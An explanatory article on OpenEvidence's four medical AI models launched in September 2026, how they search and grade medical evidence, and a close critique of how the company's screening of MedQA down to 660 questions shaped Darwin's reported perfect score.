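# OpenEvidence's four medical AI models and Darwin's perfect score on MedQA

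## OpenEvidence and the launch of September 2026

OpenEvidence is an American company that runs a free AI search tool for doctors, nurses and other clinicians. On 3 September 2026 it released four medical AI models named Osler, Sackett, Snow and Darwin. The first three went to all users of the tool and are free for any clinician whose licence the company has verified. Darwin is available by application only. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, Darwin's first users were institutional partners such as the National Organization for Rare Disorders, along with research collaborators and academic AI researchers.

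OpenEvidence's main claim was that Darwin was the first AI model to get a perfect score on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly. Physicians had screened a larger set of questions, leaving those 660. Of the three general-purpose models OpenEvidence ran alongside Darwin, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The company also reported that Darwin beat all three on three other tests. Bruce (2026) reported the MedQA result to hospital managers on 8 September in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

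The four models differ mainly in how long they work on a question and whom they are for:

- **Osler** is the fastest, answers in about five seconds, and replaces the model that had produced OpenEvidence's answers until then.
- **Sackett** searches further, for questions that turn on the weight of the evidence.
- **Snow** goes deepest of the three that clinicians can use freely, and writes a report on what it finds in the medical literature.
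- **Darwin** is for the hardest clinical cases and for research.

The company says it named them after founders of modern medicine. William Osler taught medical students at the bedside. David Sackett was a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, which bases treatment on the best available research. John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. Most clinicians will never use Darwin directly, but OpenEvidence plans to move its abilities into the other three models as its partners validate the safeguards.

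### The company and its search tool

Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded OpenEvidence in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026). Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, dates the founding to 2021. Nadler, the chief executive, had already built and sold Kensho Technologies, whose software digested financial data for investment professionals. Ziegler, the chief technology officer, came from a doctoral programme in machine learning at Harvard. Nadler thought that doctors, like Kensho's customers, had far more to read than they had time for. In OpenEvidence's January 2026 funding announcement, he said that a doctor would need nine hours a day to read only the new evidence in the top ten journals and the latest changes to the guidelines of one specialty.

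The company joined a Mayo Clinic start-up programme in 2023. That year its founding team also reported that small language models trained on medical text could outperform much larger general ones. OpenEvidence then went directly to doctors, letting them sign up by themselves as consumers, whereas medical software firms usually sell to hospital IT departments, which is slow. US clinicians register with a National Provider Identifier, the number that the federal government issues to health care providers. According to the company's own list of milestones, its phone apps date from August 2024.

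A clinician types a question in ordinary language, such as what the first-line treatment is for an adult who caught pneumonia outside hospital. The tool returns a few paragraphs with links to the studies and guidelines behind them, so that the clinician can check the sources. According to Contrary Research, the tool drew on 35 million peer-reviewed publications as of February 2025. OpenEvidence has since added features including clinical calculators, draft letters to insurers, transcription of patient visits, billing code suggestions and a voice mode.

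Publishers keep much of the best medical text behind paywalls, so OpenEvidence has worked to license it. It signed an agreement with the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2025, and one with the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its eleven specialty journals that June. In November 2025 it announced a licence for the treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Oncologists rely heavily on these guidelines. OpenEvidence also carries guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Shortly after the September launch, it announced a partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital, to build the hospital's database of cancer mutations into its answers.

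OpenEvidence is free for doctors and funded by advertising. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*, makers of drugs and medical devices buy short video advertisements that appear based on what a doctor is searching for. These advertisements are valuable because they can reach doctors as they choose a treatment. *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives a price of $70 to more than $150 per thousand views and estimates that advertising was bringing in $150 million a year as of November 2025. OpenEvidence itself said in January 2026 that it had reached $100 million in annual revenue.

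The obvious worry is that advertisers might influence the answers. Contrary Research quotes the company's assurance that its information and advertising systems are "fully unconnected". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with ads matched to the doctor's search, because the advertising system must receive some information about that search. Doctors need to know whether the advertising also affects the answers. The company says it does not, but this is the company's own account of its system.

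Its rivals earn money in other ways. UpToDate, the long-established reference work that physicians write and edit, charges subscriptions. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, includes its AI tool in paid contracts with more than 150 health systems, according to Fortune (2026).

### How many clinicians use it

By its own count, OpenEvidence had 1.12 million verified US clinicians at launch, and they had made about 40 million queries in the previous 30 days. The 1.12 million is not a count of doctors, since it includes nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as physicians. Contrary Research puts the number of active physicians in the whole country at a little over a million as of 2023. Clinicians on OpenEvidence averaged roughly 36 queries each per month, or a little more than one a day, but there is probably a smaller group of heavy users and many occasional ones.

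Use has grown fast on any measure, though the measures keep changing. In its January announcement the company reported about 18 million "clinical consultations" in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year before. It did not say how a consultation relates to a query, so the 18 million consultations and the later 40 million queries may not be comparable. The share of doctors who use the tool is also unclear. The claim in the summer of 2025 was that more than 40% of US physicians used it, and by January 2026 it was that more than 40% used it daily, on average. The Swedish business journalist Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, put the share of American doctors who use it at two thirds.

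Investors have raised their valuation of the company as it has grown, from $3.5 billion in July 2025 to $6 billion in October, $12 billion in January 2026 and $15 billion in the round that Nadler confirmed around the time of the launch.

Hospitals, and not only individual doctors, have also begun to adopt the tool. In July 2026 NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced that it would deploy OpenEvidence across all its hospitals and care sites in the New York region. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that on 3 December the company offered every US hospital and practice free integration with its electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' charts. The integration lets OpenEvidence take a patient's history into account when it answers. The company says it already has partnerships with more than 500 health systems and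 provider groups, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. It also says that at one of them, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, more than 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after the integration went live.

### Language models, retrieval and decision support

All four new models are **language models**, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Those numbers end up storing much of the text's content, including medical information, but not in a form that anyone can look up or cite. A model that relies on training alone can therefore state a wrong dose as confidently as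 a correct one, and the reader has no source to check it against.

**Retrieval** is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, a search system looks through a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. This lets it use a trial published after its training ended, and lets the doctor check the answer against its sources. Errors can still occur, because the search can miss an important study or the model can misread one.

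Hospitals and OpenEvidence class the tool as **clinical decision support**, an older and wider category covering any software that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Examples include an alert that two prescribed drugs interact badly and a calculator for stroke risk. In its post on the launch, OpenEvidence described such tools as "an aid to clinical judgment rather than a substitute for it" and cautioned that tests like MedQA examine a model working alone.

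### Benchmarks and the licensing exam

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the developer gives the model each question with its options and compares the model's choice with the **answer key**, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. The score is the percentage of matches, so it measures whether the model is right only where the key is right. The key can be wrong because the people who wrote it made mistakes, or because medicine may have moved on since then.

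MedQA imitates the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a three-step exam that doctors must pass before they can practise. The steps run from the science underlying medicine to managing patients without supervision. A typical question describes a patient in a short paragraph, with age, symptoms and test results, and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The pass mark is around 60%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

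As that title indicates, Darwin's perfect score was not the company's first. In a July 2023 press release, OpenEvidence (2023) claimed the first AI score above 90% on the USMLE, compared with reported scores of 59% for ChatGPT and 86% for Google's Med-PaLM 2. In August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) claimed the first 100% on the exam. In the company's own evaluation, OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 97%. The 2026 claim is about MedQA, a different test with questions in the style of the licensing exam.

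When Fierce Healthcare asked about the 2025 result, Nadler agreed that a USMLE score was not the best way to evaluate OpenEvidence in a clinical context. He presented the work as a way to help students prepare for the exam. A year later, the company opened a release for practising clinicians with an exam-style score.

Others have been uneasy about such scores for some time. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a continuing tension between how models perform on benchmarks and in reality, and cites the company's 2025 announcement when discussing it. Stenlund reports growing doubts about the technology's reliability when doctors use it to decide on treatment.

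OpenEvidence calls MedQA a fully independent benchmark. Outsiders wrote the questions, but OpenEvidence itself ran Darwin and its rivals on them and reported the scores. Few clinicians can use Darwin, and the OpenEvidence tool on their phones and in their hospitals' record systems answers with Osler by default. How much can doctors, and hospitals deciding whether to install the tool, infer from the 660 correct answers about Darwin's medical ability, and how much about the answers from Osler, Sackett and Snow?

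## How Osler, Sackett and Snow answer a question

All three production models search the medical literature before they write. In *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of OpenEvidence's investors, Nadler described the kind of question they have to handle. A dermatologist has a patient with both psoriasis, an immune disease of the skin, and multiple sclerosis (MS), in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Two newer classes of drug treat psoriasis by blocking immune signals, one interleukin-17 and the other interleukin-23. The wrong drug could make the MS worse, so the dermatologist needs to know which class is safer.

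### From question to cited answer

The dermatologist can add details of the case to the question. Many clinicians use the tool for practical decisions like this one. In a *Journal of the American Medical Association* study of more than 270 million OpenEvidence queries, 51.9% concerned a decision about a particular patient, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). A French-language summary of the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, and that three of the study's authors work for the company. Doctors also often ask about fields other than their own, as the dermatologist does here, and they are then less likely to notice a wrong answer.

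The system searches medical publications, not the open web. Nadler told Sequoia that other companies' medical AI had gone wrong by drawing on health blogs, whose writers often have no medical training. Paragi (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence*, a personal assessment written for teaching hospitals in Louisiana, that the licensed material includes the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* back to 1990 and systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit network that pools trial results. Full text matters for the psoriasis question because the relevant finding may be on page six of an article whose title does not mention MS. Paragi also reports that when the literature has no answer, OpenEvidence can query more than ten million observational studies that another company, Atropos Health, generated from patient records and insurance claims.

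OpenEvidence has only broadly outlined how it gets from question to answer, but researchers have described similar systems in more detail. In *MedSEBA* (2025), software picks out the medical concepts in a question, adds synonyms and related terms, and turns them into a query for PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers. A language model then summarises the retrieved studies and is instructed to give a one-sentence answer based on them. The added terms would also help the dermatologist, since a paper on one interleukin-17 drug may name only the drug and not its class.

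Paragi reports that OpenEvidence rejects any answer that it cannot link to a source. This should prevent invented references, but the model can still misread a real one. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, lists misinterpretation of accurately cited sources among the tool's limitations. In the psoriasis case, an answer could correctly cite a large drug trial but fail to mention that the trial had excluded people with MS. The dermatologist would discover this only by opening the paper.

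The clinician sees suggested follow-up questions along with the cited answer. A feature introduced in August 2023 explains why the tool cited each source. Pennic reports that if a hospital has connected its patient records, the answer can also draw on the hospital's protocols and on patient details such as several years of blood pressure readings.

### Five seconds, thirty seconds or five minutes

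Osler answers in under five seconds, which is short enough to use with the patient in the room. The company's standard search took five to ten seconds in July 2025, according to its funding announcement (OpenEvidence, 2025). Osler best suits questions that a guideline has already settled. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of which routine laboratory tests a patient should have each year after weight-loss surgery. Professional guidelines cover this, so the model mainly has to find the right one and report it accurately.

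Sackett takes about 30 seconds and completes more rounds of searching, according to TechTarget. Extra rounds help because each search can build on the last. For the psoriasis question, the first round might turn up large trials that excluded people with MS. The next could look for trials of the same drugs in MS itself, or for reports of neurological side effects. Sackett is also likely to ask for clarification, and might ask here whether the patient's MS is active and what they already take for it. Nadler said in the interview that interleukin-23 drugs are "a lot safer" for such a patient, but he named no study. A dermatologist would want to know how strong the evidence for that is, and OpenEvidence built Sackett for that sort of question.

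Snow takes about five minutes and writes a full report. OpenEvidence intends it for cases where several diagnoses are still possible, a patient's illnesses call for conflicting treatments, or the evidence is unsettled. For example, a patient on dialysis might have an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes and a recent bleed in the brain. A blood thinner would lower the risk of a stroke but could cause another bleed. Trials often exclude patients this ill, so a doctor would want to see what evidence exists for and against the drug and how well it applies to this patient.

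*OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (van Weelie, 2026) describes Snow as the successor to a feature called DeepConsult. OpenEvidence released DeepConsult widely in July 2025 as a set of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agents compared hundreds of studies in parallel, and each run used over 100 times as much computing as a standard search. Each report reached the doctor's inbox "within a matter of hours", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence raises $210M, unveils AI agents built for advanced medical research*. Snow is far faster, but it is unclear whether this is because the models and hardware have improved or because Snow reads fewer studies.

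Clinicians choose among the three based on how much time they have, and Osler is the default. But a question can look simpler than it is. If a dermatologist forgot to mention the patient's MS, the question would look like a routine one about psoriasis drugs, and the answer might be fast and well sourced but wrong for that patient.

### How EvidenceGrade rates the evidence

Citations alone can make a large trial and a few case reports look equally convincing. In July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. Nadler explained the steps in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether the question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the papers that the search retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. In doing so, it weighs the strength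 of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question. The grades are:

- **A:** the best study designs that the question allows, such as randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews, or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- **B:** suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes, or observational evidence about a treatment.
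- **C:** weaker sources such as expert opinion, or stronger studies with serious limitations in several respects.
- **D:** case reports, preclinical data or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
- **U:** the system could not assign a grade.

By these criteria, even large psoriasis trials should not get an A for the dermatologist's question if they left out people with MS, because they do not directly address this patient.

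EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, a standard way of rating medical evidence that Cochrane, the World Health Organization and most major guidelines use. According to a library guide by Pinotti, the GRADE working group formed in 2000 because the many competing grading schemes were confusing. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, by OpenEvidence's competitor iatroX, explains that GRADE reviewers assess each important outcome separately. They look for bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, evidence that fits the question only indirectly, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. An expert panel typically needs weeks or months to do this, while EvidenceGrade has only seconds.

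The two scales also treat observational studies of treatments differently. Formal GRADE usually starts them at low certainty, whereas EvidenceGrade can give them a B, which it defines as moderate. A doctor who knows GRADE could therefore think evidence graded B is stronger than it is.

EvidenceGrade also can't grade papers that the search misses, which could include the most important trial. The letter grade describes only the evidence, so a model could still misread an A-grade trial. In its press release, OpenEvidence (2026) called the feature a starting point that clinicians would help to refine, and presented it as a complement to formal reviews, which cover only a fraction of the questions doctors ask. Neither the press release nor Nadler's explanation gives a figure for how often the system's grades match those of human experts.

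### The oncology agent

OpenEvidence has gone furthest with specialist tools in cancer care. It has built an oncology "sub-agent", a part of the system that handles only cancer questions. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that this agent has digitised the treatment algorithms of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which are flowcharts that lead from a patient's cancer type, stage and earlier treatment to the recommended options. Software can follow a digital flowchart to the branch that fits the patient, without having to find the right paragraph in a long document.

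The agent is also gaining access to OncoKB, Memorial Sloan Kettering's database of cancer mutations. For each mutation, specialists at the hospital have recorded its effect on the cancer, the drugs that target it and the strength of the evidence. They do this separately for each type of cancer because the same mutation can call for different treatment in different organs. Used alone, for example, drugs that block the mutated BRAF protein can work in melanoma but do little in bowel cancer.

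*SentryLine* (2026), a system from other developers, shows one way such an agent can work. It extracts the cancer type, treatment, biomarker, line of treatment and patient group from the question, and uses them to narrow the search. A language model then searches a tree-shaped index of each guideline for relevant passages, and a separate step verifies the answer. OpenEvidence has not described its own agent in this much detail. It plans to add agents for genetics, cardiology and neurology, and Nadler says together they will act like a team of specialists that any doctor can consult.

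### What OpenEvidence has disclosed about the models

OpenEvidence has said much more about the literature its models use than about how it built them. Sequoia's summary of the Nadler interview describes an ensemble of specialised models, trained only on peer-reviewed medical literature, in place of a single large model. Paragi adds that a central "conductor" interprets the doctor's question and sends it to one of more than 160 subspecialty models. The company has also described a search system that connects findings from different papers using a map of the links between diseases, drugs and biological pathways. Paragi found no independent audit of this design and no published measures of how well the search works.

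OpenEvidence does not appear to have said whether Osler, Sackett and Snow build on another developer's **base model**. Many AI companies start with a general model and train it further for their own purpose. "Trained only on peer-reviewed literature" could mean that OpenEvidence built its models from scratch, or that it used only this literature in further training. If there is a base model, some of the models' knowledge and errors come from text that OpenEvidence did not choose.

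It is also unclear how large the models are, and whether they are three separate models or one model with three time limits. The company said at launch that the difference is in thinking time and search depth, which would fit either possibility. Outside researchers cannot easily track changes to the system. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in June 2026, they could record only the date, because the system had no version number.

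The company's early research made a case for small specialised models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), the paper from its founding team, compared 12 models on three tasks that involved reading hospital notes. One task was to judge whether a statement followed from a sentence in a patient's notes. A small model trained on journal abstracts and hospital notes got 90% right, while GPT-3, about 500 times larger, got 80.5%. The small model had an advantage because it had also trained on the task itself, while GPT-3 had only instructions and examples in its prompt. In a more even comparison between two models trained on the task, one that had learned from hospital notes scored 87.2% and a general one about four times its size scored 86.9%.

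These results are of little use for judging the present system. The tasks did not involve searching the literature or writing an answer, and the team did not test ChatGPT. The paper also found that the best training depends on the task. One model trained on hospital notes read such notes better than a larger model trained on journal articles, but scored ten points lower on licensing exam questions. OpenEvidence now answers questions from journals and guidelines, and with DeepConsult it moved towards using far more computing on hard questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that there is still heated debate over whether specialised medical models are better than general ones.

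### Are the three models equally accurate?

OpenEvidence says it holds every model in the family to "the same standard of clinical accuracy". But Van Weelie noted the day after the launch that the company had released scores only for Darwin, and it seems not to have published any for Osler, Sackett or Snow by early December.

The claim is also ambiguous. If it means the three are equally accurate on every question, a doctor who waits five minutes for Snow gets a longer report but no more accuracy. If extra searching makes answers to hard questions more accurate, Osler must be less accurate on those questions. The company may mean, more plausibly, that each model has to pass the same minimum standard before release, but it has not said what that standard is.

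Outside tests do not yet show how much accuracy a doctor gives up for speed. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general-purpose models, but they were rating the system that Osler replaced. To find out, OpenEvidence or an outside group would need to put the same questions to Osler, Sackett and Snow and have physicians count the errors without knowing which model wrote each answer.

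## How 1,273 MedQA questions became 660

Darwin's best-known result is a perfect score on 660 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's English test set. OpenEvidence left out the other 613, or 48% of the test. TechTarget reported the 660 without mentioning the rest. Leaving questions out can be reasonable, since some in MedQA lack information a doctor would need and others have the wrong answer in the key. But whoever chooses which questions count also has some control over the score.

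### Where the questions came from

Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). Most of them were computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they wanted a harder test than those then in use, some of which needed only school science. They collected 61,097 questions from doctors' licensing exams in the US, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part, the one relevant to Darwin, has 12,723 questions.

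The US questions come from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, websites that help students prepare for the exam. Some are from real exams and others from mock ones, and all were free to read online. MedQA's answer key uses the answers the websites gave.

Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and shuffled the order of the options. To stay within copyright's fair-use rules, they also deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four. They then randomly split the questions into 10,178 for training a model, 1,272 for adjusting it during development and 1,273 for the final test.

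There is no partial credit and no penalty for guessing, so a model that guessed blindly would score about 25%.

In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient's case and two asked for a single fact. In a sample of 100 from the mainland Chinese exam, 75 asked for a fact. Case questions are harder for software because it often has to work out what is wrong with the patient and then decide what to do about it. For these questions, the team's search program tended to find passages about the diagnosis but none about the treatment.

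MedQA was originally an open-book test. The team supplied 18 medical textbooks and had two doctors check 100 questions to see whether the books held enough evidence to reach the right answer. The doctors found enough for 88 of them. The paper describes no similar check of the answer key.

In 2020 that hardly mattered. The best system scored 36.7%, missing about 800 of the 1,273 test questions, so a few dozen bad ones could not have changed its score much. They matter far more when the best models miss only a handful.

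### A worked question

The following question is not from MedQA, but it has the same form:

> A 24-year-old woman has had burning pain on urination for two days. She has no fever, back pain or vaginal discharge, and she is not pregnant. Two years ago she developed a widespread rash while taking trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A urine dipstick is positive for nitrites and leukocyte esterase. Which of the following is the most appropriate treatment?
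>
> (A) Amoxicillin
> (B) Ciprofloxacin
> (C) Nitrofurantoin
> (D) Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole

The first step is the diagnosis. Nitrites in the urine suggest bacteria, and leukocyte esterase suggests white blood cells, so the woman probably has a bladder infection. Without fever or back pain, it has probably not spread to her kidneys.

The second step is choosing the drug. Her earlier rash rules out D. The bacteria that cause most bladder infections are often resistant to amoxicillin. Ciprofloxacin would probably work, but it can have serious side effects, so US doctors try to save it for patients who have no better option. That leaves nitrofurantoin, which is C.

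A model gets one mark for a correct answer whether it reasoned its way there, guessed, or had memorized the question from a website.

### How a question can be faulty

If this question said "Her blood results are shown below" but the table was missing, nobody could tell from the text whether she had severe kidney disease, which would make nitrofurantoin a poor choice. MedQA contains only text, so a question that relied on a scan, a graph or a table of results on the original website may have lost it.

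A question can also have two good answers. Nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin are both standard treatments for a simple bladder infection. If both were among the options, a doctor could defend either, but the key would accept only one. Suppose the website's version had five options, including both drugs, and the key gave nitrofurantoin. Randomly deleting one of the four options the key counted as wrong would then have a one in four chance of removing fosfomycin and fixing the question.

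Finally, the key can be wrong or out of date. Ciprofloxacin was once a common treatment for bladder infections, but in 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration advised doctors not to use it for simple ones when they had alternatives. Under an old key that still listed B, the outdated answer would be scored as correct and the current one as wrong. The random deletion can make this worse, because nitrofurantoin would count as a wrong option and have a one in four chance of being removed, which would leave the question without its best answer.

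Many questions are less clear-cut than these. One MedQA question printed by Jin and colleagues asks which test a 67-year-old man should have now. He has smoked since he was 20 and has recently needed to urinate more often. The answer key lists an abdominal ultrasound, because US guidelines recommend that men of 65 to 75 who have ever smoked be scanned once for a dangerous swelling of the aorta. Another option is a PSA blood test, which can detect prostate cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening advice, recommended against PSA screening in 2012, but in 2018 it left the decision for men of 55 to 69 to each man and his doctor.

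Most doctors would probably still choose the ultrasound. But the case for the PSA test is stronger than it was in 2012, especially for a man with urinary symptoms. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to keep this question or call it ambiguous.

### What physicians found when they checked the test

Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, had physicians check the whole test set. The team, mostly from Google, had built Med-Gemini, a medical version of the company's Gemini models, and wanted to know how much faults in the test affected the model's score. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged the answer in the key and noted any missing information.

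The physicians did not always agree, so the team needed a rule for combining their votes. A computer repeatedly drew committees of three from the physicians who had rated a question. Under the stricter rule, a question counted as faulty only if all three members of the committee objected to it. The results were:

| Fault | Share of the test set | Approximate number of questions | Agreement between physicians |
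|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 | 94% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 2.9% | 37 | 87.6% |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% | 9 | 94.6% |

Together these make up 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions. The physicians agreed least about whether the answer key was wrong. Even 87.6% agreement is less impressive than it seems, because most of the questions have nothing wrong with them, and two physicians who rarely object will agree most of the time.

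The number of questions removed depends heavily on the voting rule. When two of three votes were enough to remove a question, up to 20.9% were removed, or about 266. The same physicians reviewing the same questions could therefore produce a clean test of about 1,179 or 1,007 questions.

Cleaning the test raised Med-Gemini's score only modestly, from 91.1% on all the questions to 91.8% under the unanimous rule and 92.9% under the majority rule. Most of its mistakes were on questions that the physicians considered sound.

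By these figures, Med-Gemini missed about 113 questions, and only about 17 of them were among the 94 that the physicians unanimously rejected. It matched the answer key on the other 77 or so. This is plausible because a doctor or a model can often guess the intended answer without the missing picture. Anyone who had looked for faults only among Med-Gemini's misses would have overlooked about four out of five of the rejected questions.

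Other medical benchmarks have worse answer keys. MedCalc-Bench tests models on medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. At least 286 of its 1,047 test answers, or 27%, either cannot be calculated from the information given or differ from a fresh calculation by more than the benchmark allows. Licensed physicians also worked out 50 cases, and their answers matched the fresh calculations 37 times and the original key 10 times.

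### Why a perfect score needs a screened test

A doctor who knew everything would score about 97% on the full 1,273-question test, because correct answers to the 37 or so questions with a wrong key would be marked wrong. If the doctor also had to guess blindly on the 48 questions with missing information, the score would fall to about 94%.

A model that scored 100% on the unscreened test would therefore have beaten a perfect doctor by giving dozens of wrong answers that the key marks as correct, most likely because it had memorised the key. A perfect score can be a sign of medical knowledge only if someone has first removed or corrected the bad questions, so OpenEvidence was right to screen the test.

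According to Kucharski, the company also responded to a paper that had tested its tool by arguing that the benchmarks were not reliable enough, partly because general-purpose models had already seen the questions and answers. Using MedQA without checking it would have been inconsistent with that argument. It is harder to tell whether the company's check treated Darwin and its rivals alike.

### How OpenEvidence arrived at 660

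The fullest account of the screening is machine-written, so its details are provisional. According to that account, OpenEvidence applied exclusion rules to an existing re-annotation of MedQA by physicians. Then, in August 2026, three of the company's physicians reviewed every question that any of the tested models had missed, and 660 questions remained.

The re-annotation was probably the one by Saab and colleagues, which covers the same 1,273 questions, but this is unconfirmed. If it was, their published totals account for less than half of the 613 questions OpenEvidence removed. The unanimous rule would have removed about 94 and the majority rule about 266.

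The August review is unlikely to explain the 613 missing questions. Even if Darwin and the three comparison models had each missed 5% of the full test, a poor result for models this strong, and no two had missed the same question, the physicians would have had only about 255 questions to review. Throwing out all of them would still leave most of the 613 unexplained. The exclusion rules must have removed the rest, and those rules were probably stricter than a majority vote.

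OpenEvidence may have dropped a question if even one physician objected to it, or it may have kept only the questions on which every physician chose the answer in the key. Under the second rule, it could have removed half the questions even if fewer than half were faulty. If each of three physicians matched the key 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would match it on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the questions. That is about 652 out of 1,273. The closeness to 660 may be a coincidence, and physicians' mistakes are in fact related, since many physicians get the same hard questions wrong.

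The company's choice of rule matters because physicians also disagree about questions that are only difficult. A primary care physician may have forgotten the biochemistry that a medical student learned last month. If one such physician's wrong answer is enough to remove a question, the test loses a sound but hard question.

The Med-Gemini results provide some evidence of this. The model missed about 16% of the questions that the physicians' votes removed under the majority rule and about 7% of those they kept. Part of the difference comes from faulty questions, which even a perfect model could miss, and the rest probably comes from hard ones. If OpenEvidence used a stricter rule, its 660 questions are probably easier on average than the full 1,273.

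This would have helped all four models, not just Darwin. If the company fixed its exclusion rules before it looked at the models' answers, the rules would not have favoured its own model in particular. But they would still have made a perfect score easier for any strong model to reach.

The August review differs because the models' answers determined which questions the physicians looked at. The company's staff made the final decision on which disputed questions counted, although outsiders wrote MedQA.

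### What happens when reviewers see only the misses

A few hours spent reviewing only the questions a strong model missed can find many of the faults that affect its score, because when the model disagrees with the answer key, there is a fair chance that the key is wrong. Reviewing only the misses also has a danger, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Take a test of 700 questions, of which 670 are sound and 30 are arguable. A model misses 4 of the sound questions and 15 of the arguable ones, so it gets 681 right and scores 97.3%. Its score after screening depends on which questions the reviewers drop:

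| Questions dropped | Questions left | Misses left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 19 | 97.3% |
| The 15 arguable questions it missed | 685 | 4 | 99.4% |
| All 30 arguable questions | 670 | 4 | 99.4% |
| All 19 questions it missed | 681 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third rows give almost the same score. If the reviewers judge every question correctly, skipping the 15 arguable questions the model got right makes little difference here. The reviewers save a great deal of work, and the result is fair.

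The last row differs from the second by only four questions. The gap between 99.4% and 100% is small, but "the first perfect score" makes a headline, and whether the model gets that score depends on how the reviewers judge those four questions.

Reviewers sometimes reject sound questions by mistake. These mistakes raise a model's score if the reviewers check only the questions it missed, but leave the score about the same, on average, if they check every question. Suppose they wrongly reject one sound question in four. If they check all 670 sound questions, they will throw out about 168, including, on average, one of the model's four misses. The score stays at about 99.4% because the model loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If they check only the four misses, they will throw out one miss and no right answers, and the score rises to 99.6%.

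OpenEvidence's physicians reviewed the wrong answers from all the tested models, which is fairer than reviewing only Darwin's. If they applied the same standard to each question, a bad question was as likely to be removed when another model missed it as when Darwin did.

But even a small bias towards one model by the reviewers could still decide the ranking. Suppose a second model in the example is just as good as the first but misses four different sound questions. After the reviewers remove all 30 arguable questions, both models score 99.4%. If the reviewers also reject the four sound questions that the first model missed but keep the four that the second missed, the first gets a perfect 666 out of 666 and the second gets 662. The first then ranks slightly higher, although the two are equally accurate.

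Changing the answer key affects the models' scores more than dropping a question. Suppose the old key for the bladder infection question was ciprofloxacin, and one model chose nitrofurantoin while another chose ciprofloxacin. If the reviewers drop the question, neither model gets a mark for it. If they correct the key to nitrofurantoin, the first model gains a mark and the second loses one. That would be correct here, but on a question whose best answer is less clear, it could give the wrong model an advantage. On OpenEvidence's final set, the nearest rival was only two questions behind Darwin.

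It therefore matters whether the three physicians knew which model had missed each question, but this is unclear. They worked for the company, and in a close case, knowing that Darwin had chosen B might make it easier for them to see the merits of B, even if they didn't intend to cheat.

Hiding the models' names would not completely solve the problem. The physicians would still know that at least one strong model had disagreed with the answer key on every question they reviewed, which might make them too quick to blame the question. The usual remedy is to mix in questions that all the models got right and not tell the reviewers which are which. Reviewers who reject many of those as well are being too strict in general, but if they reject hardly any, their decisions on the missed questions are easier to trust.

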